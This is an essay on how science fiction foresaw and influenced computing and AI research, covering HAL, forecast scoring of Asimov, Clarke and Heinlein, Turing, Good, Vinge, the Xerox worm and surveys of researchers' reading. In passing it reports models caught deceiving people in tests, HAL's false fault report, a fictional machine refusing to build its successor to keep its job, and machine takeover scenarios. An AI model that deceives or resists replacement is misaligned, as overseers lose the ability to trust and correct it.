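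The three authors differ most on error. The repairman assumes that a logic, like any other computing machine, can't make mistakes, and that it can't lie. He finds Joe, the altered machine, by asking a public logic, which gives him the address. HAL calls its series "foolproof and incapable of error", then reports a fault in a part that turns out to work perfectly. In Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the staff admit that they falsified Multivac's input and output, and their commander admits that he made the decisions by tossing a coin.

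Asimov's version was the most realistic for its time, because programmers already knew that bad data produces bad answers. But a language model can make false statements even when its hardware and data are good, because it generates text that is likely to follow the question, and likely text may be untrue. Researchers have also caught models deceiving people in tests, so the repairman could not rely on a language model to give him the right address.

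### What the specialists made of HAL

In the novel, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. David Stork marked the date with *HAL's Legacy* (1997), for which he asked specialists to compare HAL with real systems. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, wrote about chess; Ravishankar Iyer wrote about reliability, and Ray Kurzweil about speech recognition. The Deseret News article *Man's Computer Odyssey Is Still Light Years From HAL* (1996) reported that computer speech, vision and lip-reading were then rudimentary. In 2001, Stork judged that real computers had passed HAL in three areas and fallen far short in six, but those judgments are now out of date.

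| Ability | Stork's verdict in 2001 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Ahead of HAL | A program on a phone can beat the world champion |
| Hardware and graphics | Ahead | Much further ahead |
| Speech | Far short | Computers transcribe conversation and can speak in voices that pass for human |
| Language | Far short | Chatbots discuss almost any subject fluently |
| Vision | Far short | Models describe photographs and video, with some mistakes |
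| Lip-reading | Far short | Better than professional lip-readers in some tests |
| Planning | Far short | AI agents complete long software projects, but less reliably than HAL runs a ship |
| Common sense | Far short | Models handle most everyday questions, with occasional odd failures |

Lip-reading is a good test because *2001: A Space Odyssey* sets a high standard for it. HAL learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it by watching their mouths through a window. According to the press report *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Clarke thought this was the only implausible scene in the film. Stork showed the scene to a professional lip-reader, who could not follow it. In 2016 Joon Son Chung and colleagues trained a network on British television broadcasts. It got about half the words right, compared with about a quarter for professionals. By 2023 the best systems got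 more than four words in five right on recorded talks. HAL's task is harder because the astronauts face each other, so it sees them mostly from the side.

The specialists also misjudged how computers would catch up. According to Hubbard's *Review of Hal's Legacy*, Minsky complained that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and believed that a general machine like HAL would need better ways to represent knowledge. Douglas Lenat, who agreed, had employed people since the 1980s to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Roger Schank, an expert on language who had once expected a HAL by 2001, came to regard the book as an obituary for the humanlike machine. Most of the missing abilities arrived when engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, a method closer to Clarke's novel than to Lenat's project. In a review of *HAL's Legacy*, Danny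 Yee (1997) blamed the film's errors about AI on the research field rather than on Clarke and Kubrick. This seems fair, and the criticism applies to some of the book's contributors too.

### Scoring the authors' forecasts

Three machines are too few to show how well science fiction writers foresee technology. The largest attempt to measure this excluded their fiction. Holden Karnofsky reported on it in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned the study from Arb Research, a small consultancy, to learn whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert A. Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because they had a reputation for being right.

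Arb gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and picked out every prediction it could find about technology or its effects. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the author's dated ones. Karnofsky's main results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. He left the ambiguous/near-miss group out of his hit rates, but the last column below counts it as wrong.

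| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the harder predictions, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21, Clarke 14 times out of 24 and Heinlein once out of 17. Karnofsky gives no separate figure for computing. For predictions only about what technology would be able to do, the hit rates were 73 per cent for Asimov, 51 for Clarke and 41 for Heinlein. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected three-dimensional television in slowly turning transparent cubes.

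Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and called the overall record "fine". He admits there is no clear standard for a good score. The figures also cover what the three men said as commentators, so they don't measure how accurate Multivac, HAL or Heinlein's Mike were. The choice of authors may also be biased, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly were perhaps less likely to become one of the Big Three.

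Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a different set of futurists, thinks the scoring was too generous. He objects to leaving out near misses, which he considers misses. The table shows how much this could matter, though the last column is a lower limit because it also counts predictions that were merely unclear. Arb also marked as right some passages that Luu would not call predictions. One consisted of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and in others the writer expected an existing trend to continue. Scores for such loose statements can't be compared with scores for precise forecasts. Even so, Luu accepts that the three writers would outscore his futurists, the best of whom scored 10 per cent.

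Heinlein's forecast that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent shows how much a score depends on who assigns it. Arb first marked the forecast right, apparently because autopilots and an airborne military command post existed, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was plainly wrong.

The main reply to Luu, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, mostly defends a separate grading of Kurzweil's forecasts, but it also argues that some wrong predictions are much closer than others. Someone who predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010 is wrong if it happens in 2011, but far less wrong than someone who predicted an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. A strict score treats the two alike, which is a good reason to report near misses separately here, though doing so doesn't make up for predictions that are too vague to be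 proved wrong.

In 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to repeat a small part of Arb's work. The models extracted ten predictions that matched Arb's from one newspaper article by Asimov, and gave seven of them the same score. That suggests moderate agreement, but ten predictions from one article are too few to show whose grading is better.

### Why some predictions had to come true

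People often judge science fiction by a list of its successes. In a film recommended by The Marginalian (2014), Joe Hanson argues that one correct prediction might be lucky, but "this many right answers can't be luck". Whether that many right answers could be luck depends on how many wrong answers there were.

Suppose writers publish 5,000 stories, each with one guess about the future, and each guess has a 1 in 500 chance of coming true. On average ten will come true, even though no writer has any foresight, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000. A magazine could fill an article with the ten successes without mentioning the other 4,990 guesses. If the same ten successes had come from 100 guesses, the writers would have been right 50 times as often, but the article would look the same.

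The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* calls early science fiction's record on computers "ridiculously askew". Its ratio of a dozen wrong predictions for every right one is an impression, and the real numbers are unknown. It also warns that people stretch the facts to create successes, for example by treating laser weapons as proof that 1930s magazines were right about death rays. Few writers claimed to be prophets. The magazine Big Issue recalls that Asimov denied having a gift for prediction and cited his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain and appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

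A story with many correct details is harder to put down to luck, but less so when the details are related. Leinster described home terminals, a national network, video calls, searches for facts, blocked questions and the loss of privacy. If each of these six details had an independent 1 in 5 chance of being right, a story would have a 1 in 15,625 chance of getting all six, and the chance that at least one of 5,000 stories did so would be about 27 per cent. But a writer who imagines a networked terminal in every home is more likely to think of video calls and lost privacy too. If the first detail has a 1 in 5 chance, and each of the others has an even chance once the ones before it are right, about 31 of the 5,000 stories would get all six.

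No other story of the 1940s is known to match Leinster's on all six, so he probably had some insight into what linked machines would do to ordinary life. He was less reliable about what the machines would invent. Besides the poison for blondes, his logics design a perpetual-motion machine and a device that lets a child carry off a bank's gold reserve by moving through extra dimensions.

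## Documented cases: from Butler and Turing to Vinge and the Web

A writer can describe a technology accurately, as Leinster did with his "logics", without influencing anyone who later built it. The table lists the kinds of evidence for influence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A paper cites a story for an idea | The researcher knew the story and thought it relevant | Whether the idea came from the story, or the story came in later as an illustration |
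| A researcher recalls a story as an inspiration | The story mattered to the researcher, at least in memory | Whether the memory is accurate, and what the story changed |
| A researcher borrows a name from a story | The researcher knew the story by the time the work needed a name | Whether anything except the name came from it |
| The work resembles a story | Nothing about influence | Whether the researcher had ever heard of the story |

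A citation is the best evidence because the researcher wrote it at the time and anyone can check it. Recollections usually come decades later, and people forget where their ideas came from. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge wrote in his notes that he clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it. The nearest things he could find were writings on how to deal with extraterrestrials, including an article in the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

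Even a citation does not show how much a story influenced a researcher, who may have added it to an argument that was already complete. It helps to ask what the story supplied and whether the researcher would have done much the same work without it. Dates and the researcher's other sources often narrow the possible answers. Influence can also go unrecorded, since a scientist who took an idea from a novel might well leave the novel out of a technical bibliography.

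### Turing and *Erewhon*

In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Eventually, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* for the idea. His 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which introduced the Turing test, also lists "The Book of the Machines", from *Erewhon*, in its bibliography.

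Turing had known Butler's novel since his late teens, when by his mother's account it was a particular favourite. She thought it had "possibly" set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine, but this was her guess, published after his death, and not his own recollection. In 1948 Turing met P. N. Furbank, who published a book on Butler that year and became one of his closest friends.

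Butler's main contribution was to treat machines as a rival species, by asking what would happen if Darwin's theory of evolution applied to them. In a 1948 report, without mentioning Butler, Turing compared the prospect of superior machines to that of another animal species overtaking humanity. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he named the pig and the rat as possible rivals but thought machines were the nearer danger. He said that if machines ever overtook people, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

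Turing also used evolution as a model for how to build intelligent machines, which Butler had not done. In the 1950 paper he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine's structure corresponds to inherited material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution because an intelligent experimenter can pick promising changes instead of waiting for chance ones.

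Turing would probably have done most of this work without Butler. He had described a universal computing machine in 1936 for a problem in mathematical logic, and he spent the war breaking codes with the help of machines. *Erewhon* contains no hint of how to make a machine that learns. Butler's most plausible influence is on Turing's conclusion that the machines would take over. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed that conclusion as comic-strip material. But Turing returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that he meant it, even if he enjoyed annoying people with it.

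### Good's intelligence explosion

Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* dates his first shift there to 27 May 1941. So he could have heard Turing's views on machines directly, though his published account of the intelligence explosion does not depend on them.

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that set off an intelligence explosion by designing its own successors would be the last invention people need ever make. This would hold only if the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

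This acknowledgement is explicit but vague, since Good names no author or title. For the explosion argument he cites three earlier publications, all his own, since their numbers fall within a long run of his works in the alphabetical reference list. He had made the argument at least once before, in a 1959 lecture. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes him as saying that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He said the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it, so people should give them the aim of serving human beings.

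In the only story Good describes in the 1965 paper, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that even a selfish machine could keep improving itself by acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it. Fiction made a real contribution by giving him an objection to answer, although his argument would have been complete without it.

Good's account of what led him to write the 1965 paper does not mention fiction. In 1996 he told the statistician David Banks that he had been "provoked" by the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's simple learning network, which Good had evaluated for IBM. He also named a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain stores what it learns in groups of neurons that become active together. Much of the paper develops Hebb's theory, and far more of it covers memory, meaning and communication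 than the intelligence explosion.

Good was right that the argument was unfamiliar to many scientists. He mentions B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. But the idea had also appeared outside science fiction. In 1949 lectures that Muehlhauser also quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann described machines that build more complex machines, which then build even more complex ones.

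The same paper includes an example of mere resemblance. Good suggested linking artificial neurons with tiny short-range radio transmitters, and representing the strength of each connection by how accurately the two ends were tuned. Stapledon's Martians and birds also form minds by radio. Good cites no novel for this, and he explained to Banks that radio would save an enormous amount of wiring between billions of neurons, which is enough to explain the idea's appeal without any influence from fiction.

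### Minsky, Asimov and HAL

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research in the 1950s, gave fiction more credit than any other leading researcher discussed here. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 1992 newspaper article in which he said that after Asimov's "Runaround" appeared in March 1942, "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work." He was sure that people would someday build robots that think, and he wondered how they would think and what they would think about.

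Minsky was fourteen when the story came out. He gave this account fifty years later, in a tribute published within a week of Asimov's death, where he was unlikely to play down the debt. Even so, he was specific about the story, the date and the effect. His account also fits a note he wrote the same year to unpublished chapters of *The Turing Option*, his novel with Harry Harrison. Minsky (1992) explained that the chapters concerned the same problem Asimov had explored, how to keep a robot or a person from going insane. He planned to use the material in another book, and thought the only right title would be Asimov's word "Robopsychology".

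Asimov's story "Runaround" led Minsky to wonder how a robot's mind might work. In the story, a robot runs in circles because two of its built-in rules pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so readers have to think about what goes on inside it. Asimov does not explain how to build a mind that has rules. In 1951 Minsky helped build a vacuum-tube machine that learned by strengthening connections, an approach that came from Hebb, not Asimov. Without "Runaround", Minsky might have gone into another field, or some other story might have had the same effect. If he had gone into AI anyway, his early machine would probably have looked much the same.

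Minsky also influenced the writers. Kruglinski (2007), in *Discover Interview*, counts Asimov among the people Minsky influenced, and the two were friends. But Minsky told Scientific American, in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky*, that Asimov declined to see the robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The research came before the fiction in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Minsky and Good advised on the film, and Clarke credited them with HAL's way of learning. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from the university where Good spent his later career, says he went to Hollywood as an adviser in 1967, but a photograph printed with Banks's interview shows him at the Borehamwood studios in England during production. Stanley Kubrick also had scientists interviewed for the film. Slashdot's *Looking Back On Looking Forward*, quoting The Independent, reports that Good suggested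 in his interview that computers might have personality traits, and that he still thought so in 2005.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked on the future of AI at Oxford, told Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* that he saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* on television as a teenager and was "hooked". The film later informed his research. Anything he learned about machine minds from HAL may have come partly from Good and Minsky. In that case, Kubrick and Clarke made a researcher's idea memorable and brought it to a much larger audience, but did not invent it.

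### Vinge's nine stories

In a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The paper cites more fiction than any other research paper discussed here. Nine of its thirty listed sources are works of fiction, two of them his own, and they serve quite different purposes in his argument.

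| Claim in the paper | What Vinge cites for it |
|---|---|
| Computers will soon match the brain's power | Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, a non-fiction book |
| Intelligent machines will design better ones | Good's 1965 paper |
| Large networks, with their users, may "wake up" | Nothing |
| The great changes might take only hours | Greg Bear's "Blood Music" |
| Societies might outlaw thinking machines | Frank Herbert's *Dune* |
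| An immortal mind that never grows would start to repeat itself | Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness" |
| People have long dreamed of linking brains to computers | Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" and Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" |
| An internet that wakes up along with all mankind could be a nightmare | Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* |
| Pieces of a self could be copied and merged | Nothing |

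The paper's forecast rests on the trend in computer hardware and on Good's argument, so it would stand without the nine stories. The stories provide the paper's most vivid pictures of what might follow. Bear's story concerns living cells, and Bear chose the speed of the change, so it is not evidence that a real transition could take hours. Swanwick's novel shows why someone might dread a joined humanity, but it has no bearing on whether one will form. In *Dune*, people obey a law against thinking machines. Vinge argues that a real law of this kind would fail, because whoever broke it would gain a military and economic advantage.

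The claim about waking networks is the closest to Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which is not on the list. Vinge read widely in the field and may well have known the story. He also had a real example in USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He called its users a "group mind" and thought that the people who ran computers would have been overwhelmed without each other's help. In his version of the idea, unlike Clarke's, the users are part of what wakes.

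The passage on merging selves has no citation either. Vinge asks what will become of the ego when it can be copied and merged, and when a mind can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. A year earlier he had published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose dog-like Tines become different people as members join or leave their packs. He does not mention the novel, though it is the obvious parallel, and he may have worked out the idea for both at the same time.

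Vinge is a difficult example of fiction influencing science because he both taught computer science and wrote novels, so nothing had to pass from an author to a researcher. He says that awareness of the coming change spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and gives four sources: Bear's story, a satirical history of computers by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, and two pieces of his own. His own pieces can't count as outside confirmation of his claim.

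Vinge's fiction contributed an idea that a hardware trend could not. He writes that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, were perhaps the first to feel the effects of the singularity. They could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, as Stapledon did. When they extrapolated computing carefully, they began to find "an opaque wall across the future", because writers cannot work out what characters far cleverer than themselves would do. Good had predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, and Vinge added that nobody could foresee what would follow. He presents this as something novelists had learned by trying. It is the clearest case here of writing fiction as a way of thinking about superintelligence, though it rests on the testimony of one person, who was both a novelist and a computer scientist.

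### The worms at Xerox

The best-documented borrowing from science fiction in research on collective and distributed systems is the name "worm". John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a "tapeworm", a program that nobody can kill and that copies itself through a continental computer network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), an account of experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, opens with a long quotation from the novel.

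The laboratory had more than a hundred Alto computers joined by a local network, and most of them stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one machine with a hundred parts. Their worm was a program that ran on several computers at once, with a copy called a *segment* on each. To find another computer, a segment sent a query to a particular machine to check whether it was free. Idle machines ran a memory test that replied that they were. The segment then sent the idle machine a request to restart and load its new program from the segment, which added one computer to the worm.

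The segments regularly reported to each other. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and assigned one segment to find a replacement. This took few messages in a small worm but many in a large one, because n segments that all report to each other send n(n − 1) messages per round. Four segments send 12 messages and a hundred send 9,900.

Shoch and Hupp put their worms to ordinary uses. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they requested and kept working if a computer failed. A third divided the calculations for animation among computers, and a fourth tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines. To reassure colleagues, the programmers left out the code for using disks, so a worm could not damage anyone's files.

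Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it moved. Whenever somebody restarted a machine, the worm took it over, loaded the faulty program and crashed it again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp wrote that one began to imagine "a scene straight out of Brunner's novel". They had built in an emergency stop, and a special message sent over the network shut down every segment of the worm, leaving about a hundred crashed machines around the building.

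The technical idea came from work on computer networks, not from Brunner's novel. Shoch and Hupp say their work grew out of efforts to control network measurements across many machines. They had apparently already begun experimenting with programs that moved between computers when a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out the novel's relevance. Their history of earlier systems includes Creeper, a program Bob Thomas wrote to move from one computer to another across the ARPANET. Ray Tomlinson's version could also copy itself, and a program called Reaper tracked down the copies. Much of this earlier work dates from the early 1970s, before the novel appeared.

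Muehlhauser's timeline nevertheless credits Brunner with introducing the self-propagating worm, although Creeper came earlier. Cox's statement in *Worms and Distributed Computations* (2008) that the ideas "probably predate the book" fits the evidence better. Brunner was also not the only source of imagery, since Shoch and Hupp had once described a similar program in terms of *The Blob*, a science fiction film about a jelly that grows by swallowing people.

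Brunner may have contributed slightly more than the word "worm". Shoch and Hupp called his model "very provocative", and they included their emergency stop because of what they described as an ill-formed but very real concern about a runaway. His novel about an unstoppable program could easily have prompted that concern, but they do not say it did, and anyone who had seen a copying program misbehave could have taken the same precaution. Programmers still use "worm" for a program that spreads by itself across a network, though they now usually mean a hostile one.

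### Berners-Lee and Clarke's telephones

Tim Berners-Lee's link to Clarke rests on his own recollection. In a 1997 TIME profile, he remembered reading "Dial F for Frankenstein" as an adolescent. He described it as being about the point at which enough computers are connected for the whole system to start to "breathe, think, react autonomously". Clarke's story is about telephone exchanges. Berners-Lee had remembered the idea of a threshold but, after years of working with computers, had replaced the telephones with computers.

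People often describe the story as an inspiration for the web, but in the profile Berners-Lee does not say that it gave him the idea. He also warned against thinking of the web as literally alive or as a global brain, though he expected it to develop "emergent properties" that would change society in unpredictable ways. The interviewer was keener on the comparison and opened the profile by calling the web a giant electronic brain for the planet. Questions about this idea may well have reminded Berners-Lee of Clarke.

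The rest of the profile gives a detailed history in which fiction plays no part. Berners-Lee's parents had worked on the Ferranti Mark I, an early commercial computer. He was bad at remembering random connections, such as which name went with which face. In 1980, during six months at CERN, the European physics laboratory, he wrote a program called Enquire to keep track of such links. It used *hypertext*, documents containing words that lead to other documents, an idea that Vannevar Bush had outlined in 1945 and Ted Nelson had promoted since the 1960s. In 1989 Berners-Lee wanted colleagues to read his database instead of constantly asking him questions, and proposed linking CERN's documents in the same way.

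Berners-Lee's most important decision was to tolerate broken links. Earlier hypertext systems kept a central record of every link, so that the system could remove all the links to a document when somebody deleted it. Their designers told him that this record made it impossible to extend the systems to the whole world. Berners-Lee gave up the central record, which let anyone add or remove a page without telling anybody else but meant that some links led nowhere. This problem does not arise in Clarke's story, where the exchanges work together perfectly as soon as somebody connects them.

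If Berners-Lee had never read Clarke, he would still have had the memory problem, the job at CERN, hypertext and the internet. Clarke's story may have made a worldwide system of connected computers seem exciting, or made him watch for effects that no single user intended. His remark about emergent properties is some evidence for that.

### From Stapledon to collective superintelligence

Sandberg's essay *We, Borg*, from the late 1990s, takes more from fiction than any other work discussed here. He asks whether people could become a group mind and whether they should want to. He calls such a mind a "borganism", a word that *Star Trek* fans had recently coined from the Borg. He opens several sections with quotations from Stapledon, and one, from *Star Maker* (1937), refers to a "superintelligence which can be attained only by a psychically unified community". Stapledon used the word for a group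 of minds more than seventy-five years before Bostrom's book.

Sandberg takes from Stapledon the ideas that radio could do the work of telepathy and that members of a larger mind could still be individuals. He draws on the Borg Queen for the idea that some members might specialise in organising the rest. He also suggests that the Borg have blank faces because people who share their feelings directly don't need to smile at each other.

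But he develops these ideas with material from science and engineering. His examples of partly joined systems in nature are ant trails, the cells of the body and patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated. He characterises a group mind by how much information its members exchange and the pattern of connections between them. He estimates that speech and gesture carry perhaps 10 to 100 bits per second, while the fibres between the halves of the brain could carry about ten billion. He thinks a true group mind would probably need the higher rate, and notes that the mobile networks of the time were about a thousand times too slow.

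Sandberg borrowed the pattern of connections for group minds from the design of computers with many processors. If each of 1,024 members had a direct link to every other, the group would need 523,776 links. In a *hypercube*, each member connects to only ten others, so the group needs 5,120 links, and a message can still reach anyone in at most ten steps. Sandberg also expected group minds to suffer from known faults of human groups, including the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in teams of AI agents nearly thirty years later.

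The influence of fiction on Sandberg's essay is about as well documented as such influence can be. Without Stapledon and *Star Trek*, he could still have written about networks of brains, but he would have lacked his vocabulary, several of his design options and probably his reason for raising the subject.

Sandberg's influence on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is harder to show. Bostrom observes, as Sandberg had, that a collective superintelligence does best on problems that divide easily into parts, and that it might become a single mind if its members became more and more closely integrated. Sandberg had also described organisations and states as simple group minds with slow communication, and Bostrom uses firms and countries as examples of collective intelligence.

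Bostrom had plenty of opportunities to pick up the idea from Sandberg. Sandberg joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford in 2006 and wrote a report on brain emulation with him. In the 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list discussed the future of intelligence, and Muehlhauser says they proposed many ideas there that Bostrom and others later published. Much of the early discussion was private, so historians cannot check who said what. In "We, Borg", Sandberg cites a 1997 paper by Bostrom, but this is the only citation between them there, and it doesn't show influence in the other direction. Sandberg says he took the point about dividing up problems from studies of human groups, and Bostrom could have done the same.

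Bostrom does acknowledge a related debt to Vinge. His book opens with the paths by which superintelligence might arise, as Brundage (2015) explains in a review. One path is improving networks and organisations, and here Bostrom credits Vinge's 1993 paper with suggesting that the internet might become a unified mind. He thinks this is more plausible if many people improve the network over many years than if it happens by accident. Vinge's influence on Bostrom is therefore documented. Vinge cited Stapledon, Bear and Swanwick, but he cited nobody for the idea that Bostrom credits to him.

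### The same sources for writers and researchers

Authors and researchers could also have reached the same ideas without influencing each other, because both were following the same science. This would explain many resemblances. Before 1950, mathematicians had described neurons as switches, engineers had built electronic computers, and the founders of cybernetics had compared brains with self-regulating machines. Good (1959) remarked that people had made tools to assist thought for two thousand years, but that many scientists began to take thinking machines seriously only when electronic computers arrived. Novelists read about the same computers in the newspapers, and some knew the technology at first hand, such as Clarke, who had worked on radar during the war.

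Clarke and the scientists could have drawn the notion of a critical size separately from nuclear physics. In Clarke's story, dated 1963, the telephone network wakes because it has passed a threshold, like a lump of uranium. In 1949 von Neumann had said that machines below a "critical size" can build only simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". In 1950 Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which an incoming idea produces on average less than one idea in return, and asked whether a machine could be made to go critical. By 1959 Good was also writing of an "explosion". All three wrote before Clarke, so his story cannot have inspired them, and there is no sign that he took the comparison from them. Chain reactions were widely known after Hiroshima, and von Neumann had helped to design the bomb.

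Something similar seems to have happened with stories about rival military computers. D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, and Muehlhauser points out that C. M. Cade made much the same argument in a non-fiction work that year. Cade expected some nation to build a machine that could outthink its leaders. Limiting the machine's information would make its advice worse, so the leaders would end up giving it everything and following its decisions. Other nations would have to do the same or submit, until one authority ruled the Earth. Copying is unlikely because both works appeared in the same year. Both men lived during an arms race in which computers already tracked bombers.

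Writers and researchers shared mistakes as well. Good told Banks that when he worked on the Manchester computer project in the late 1940s, he thought one computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles. He said many others thought so too, though his head of department, Max Newman, foresaw a large industry. Asimov seems to have made the same mistake from the same evidence when he imagined Multivac, one machine for a whole country.

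When a researcher and a story share a general idea, both may have taken it from a common source. That explanation works less well for accidental details. Anyone who thought hard about early computers might have imagined a program that copied itself, but nothing in network engineering suggests calling it a tapeworm. Turing could have concluded from his own work that machines would take control, but that work would not have given him the title *Erewhon*. Such details prove that a researcher knew a story, even when the larger idea was available elsewhere.

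The explanation also leaves out the order in which people met these ideas. Turing, Minsky, Berners-Lee and Sandberg all came across the stories in their teens. In 1942 a fourteen-year-old could buy *Astounding*, though Hebb's book would not be published for another seven years and no general-purpose electronic computer existed. Minsky might eventually have reached the same question through the science, but by his own account he already had it.

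## What interviews and citation counts show

Turing, Minsky, Vinge and Berners-Lee left some record of the stories they knew, but a few famous people may not be typical of the many thousands who work on computers and AI. People had discussed the link between AI and science fiction for decades, as McCarty noted in *AI & SF?* (2022), but hardly anyone had studied it systematically. Since about 2009, scholars have interviewed researchers, counted mentions of science fiction in papers and, in one case, examined a researcher's library.

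### Twenty researchers and what they read

The main study of AI researchers, *What AI researchers read* (Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, 2022), is a small pilot. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six areas of AI in which literature played a part, and combined the interviews with evidence published by others. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples from each area.

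| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Research focus | *Neuromancer* made a networking team think about a cooler interface; Agatha Christie's novels helped a specialist in computers and emotion to understand people |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be a real Susan Calvin, the robot expert in the stories |
| Community | An AI centre named communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them |
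| Explaining research | Researchers mention *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* to the public, sometimes to explain how little their work resembles the story |
| Ethics | Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped one researcher to think about minds, and *Madame Bovary* made another more self-aware about ethics |
| Future societies | Banks's Culture novels served as a model of a possible future, as did the lives of the Bloomsbury group for a world without work |

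The networking team's case is the most useful one for judging where research ideas come from. The researcher said that *Neuromancer* influenced the team's work when the novel came out, but that its research ideas were not Gibson's. Similarly, the programmers at Xerox took a name and some vivid imagery from Brunner's novel for a program they had designed on other grounds.

Dillon says that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many turn out to be false or less clear than they seem. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction with the idea. His fictional space elevator did directly influence Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

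Dillon judges the known cases to be "very rare", but twenty interviews are too few to estimate a percentage. Even if one in ten AI researchers had taken a research idea from a novel, a random group of twenty would include none of them about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰).

Researchers elsewhere may also have different habits. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) mainly classifies 115 fictional AI systems, but it also mentions two Japanese researchers who drew on fiction. Jun Rekimoto's system for seeing through another person's eyes, JackIn, takes its name from a phrase in *Neuromancer*. Masahiko Inami said that the camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell* influenced his use of reflective material to make objects look transparent. Fiction influenced Inami more directly than it did the networking team, because the story suggested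 what the technology should do.

The British interviewees seemed to share a fairly narrow set of stories, mostly by white British and American men. Dillon suggests that knowing these stories may help some people feel at home in AI research and make others feel they do not belong.

### How often computing papers mention science fiction

Counting mentions in published papers covers far more people than interviews can. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. They found "science fiction" or one of five variants, such as "sci-fi", in 83 papers. In 31 of those the mention was trivial, as when a paper tested a video game set in space. That left 52 papers, or 0.9 per cent of the total, and only 21 of them named a particular work or author.

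The largest group, 16 papers, was about design theory, including the use of invented stories to explore possible products. Another ten were about robots and AI. The rest dealt with new ways to control computers, visions of the future and technology for the body.

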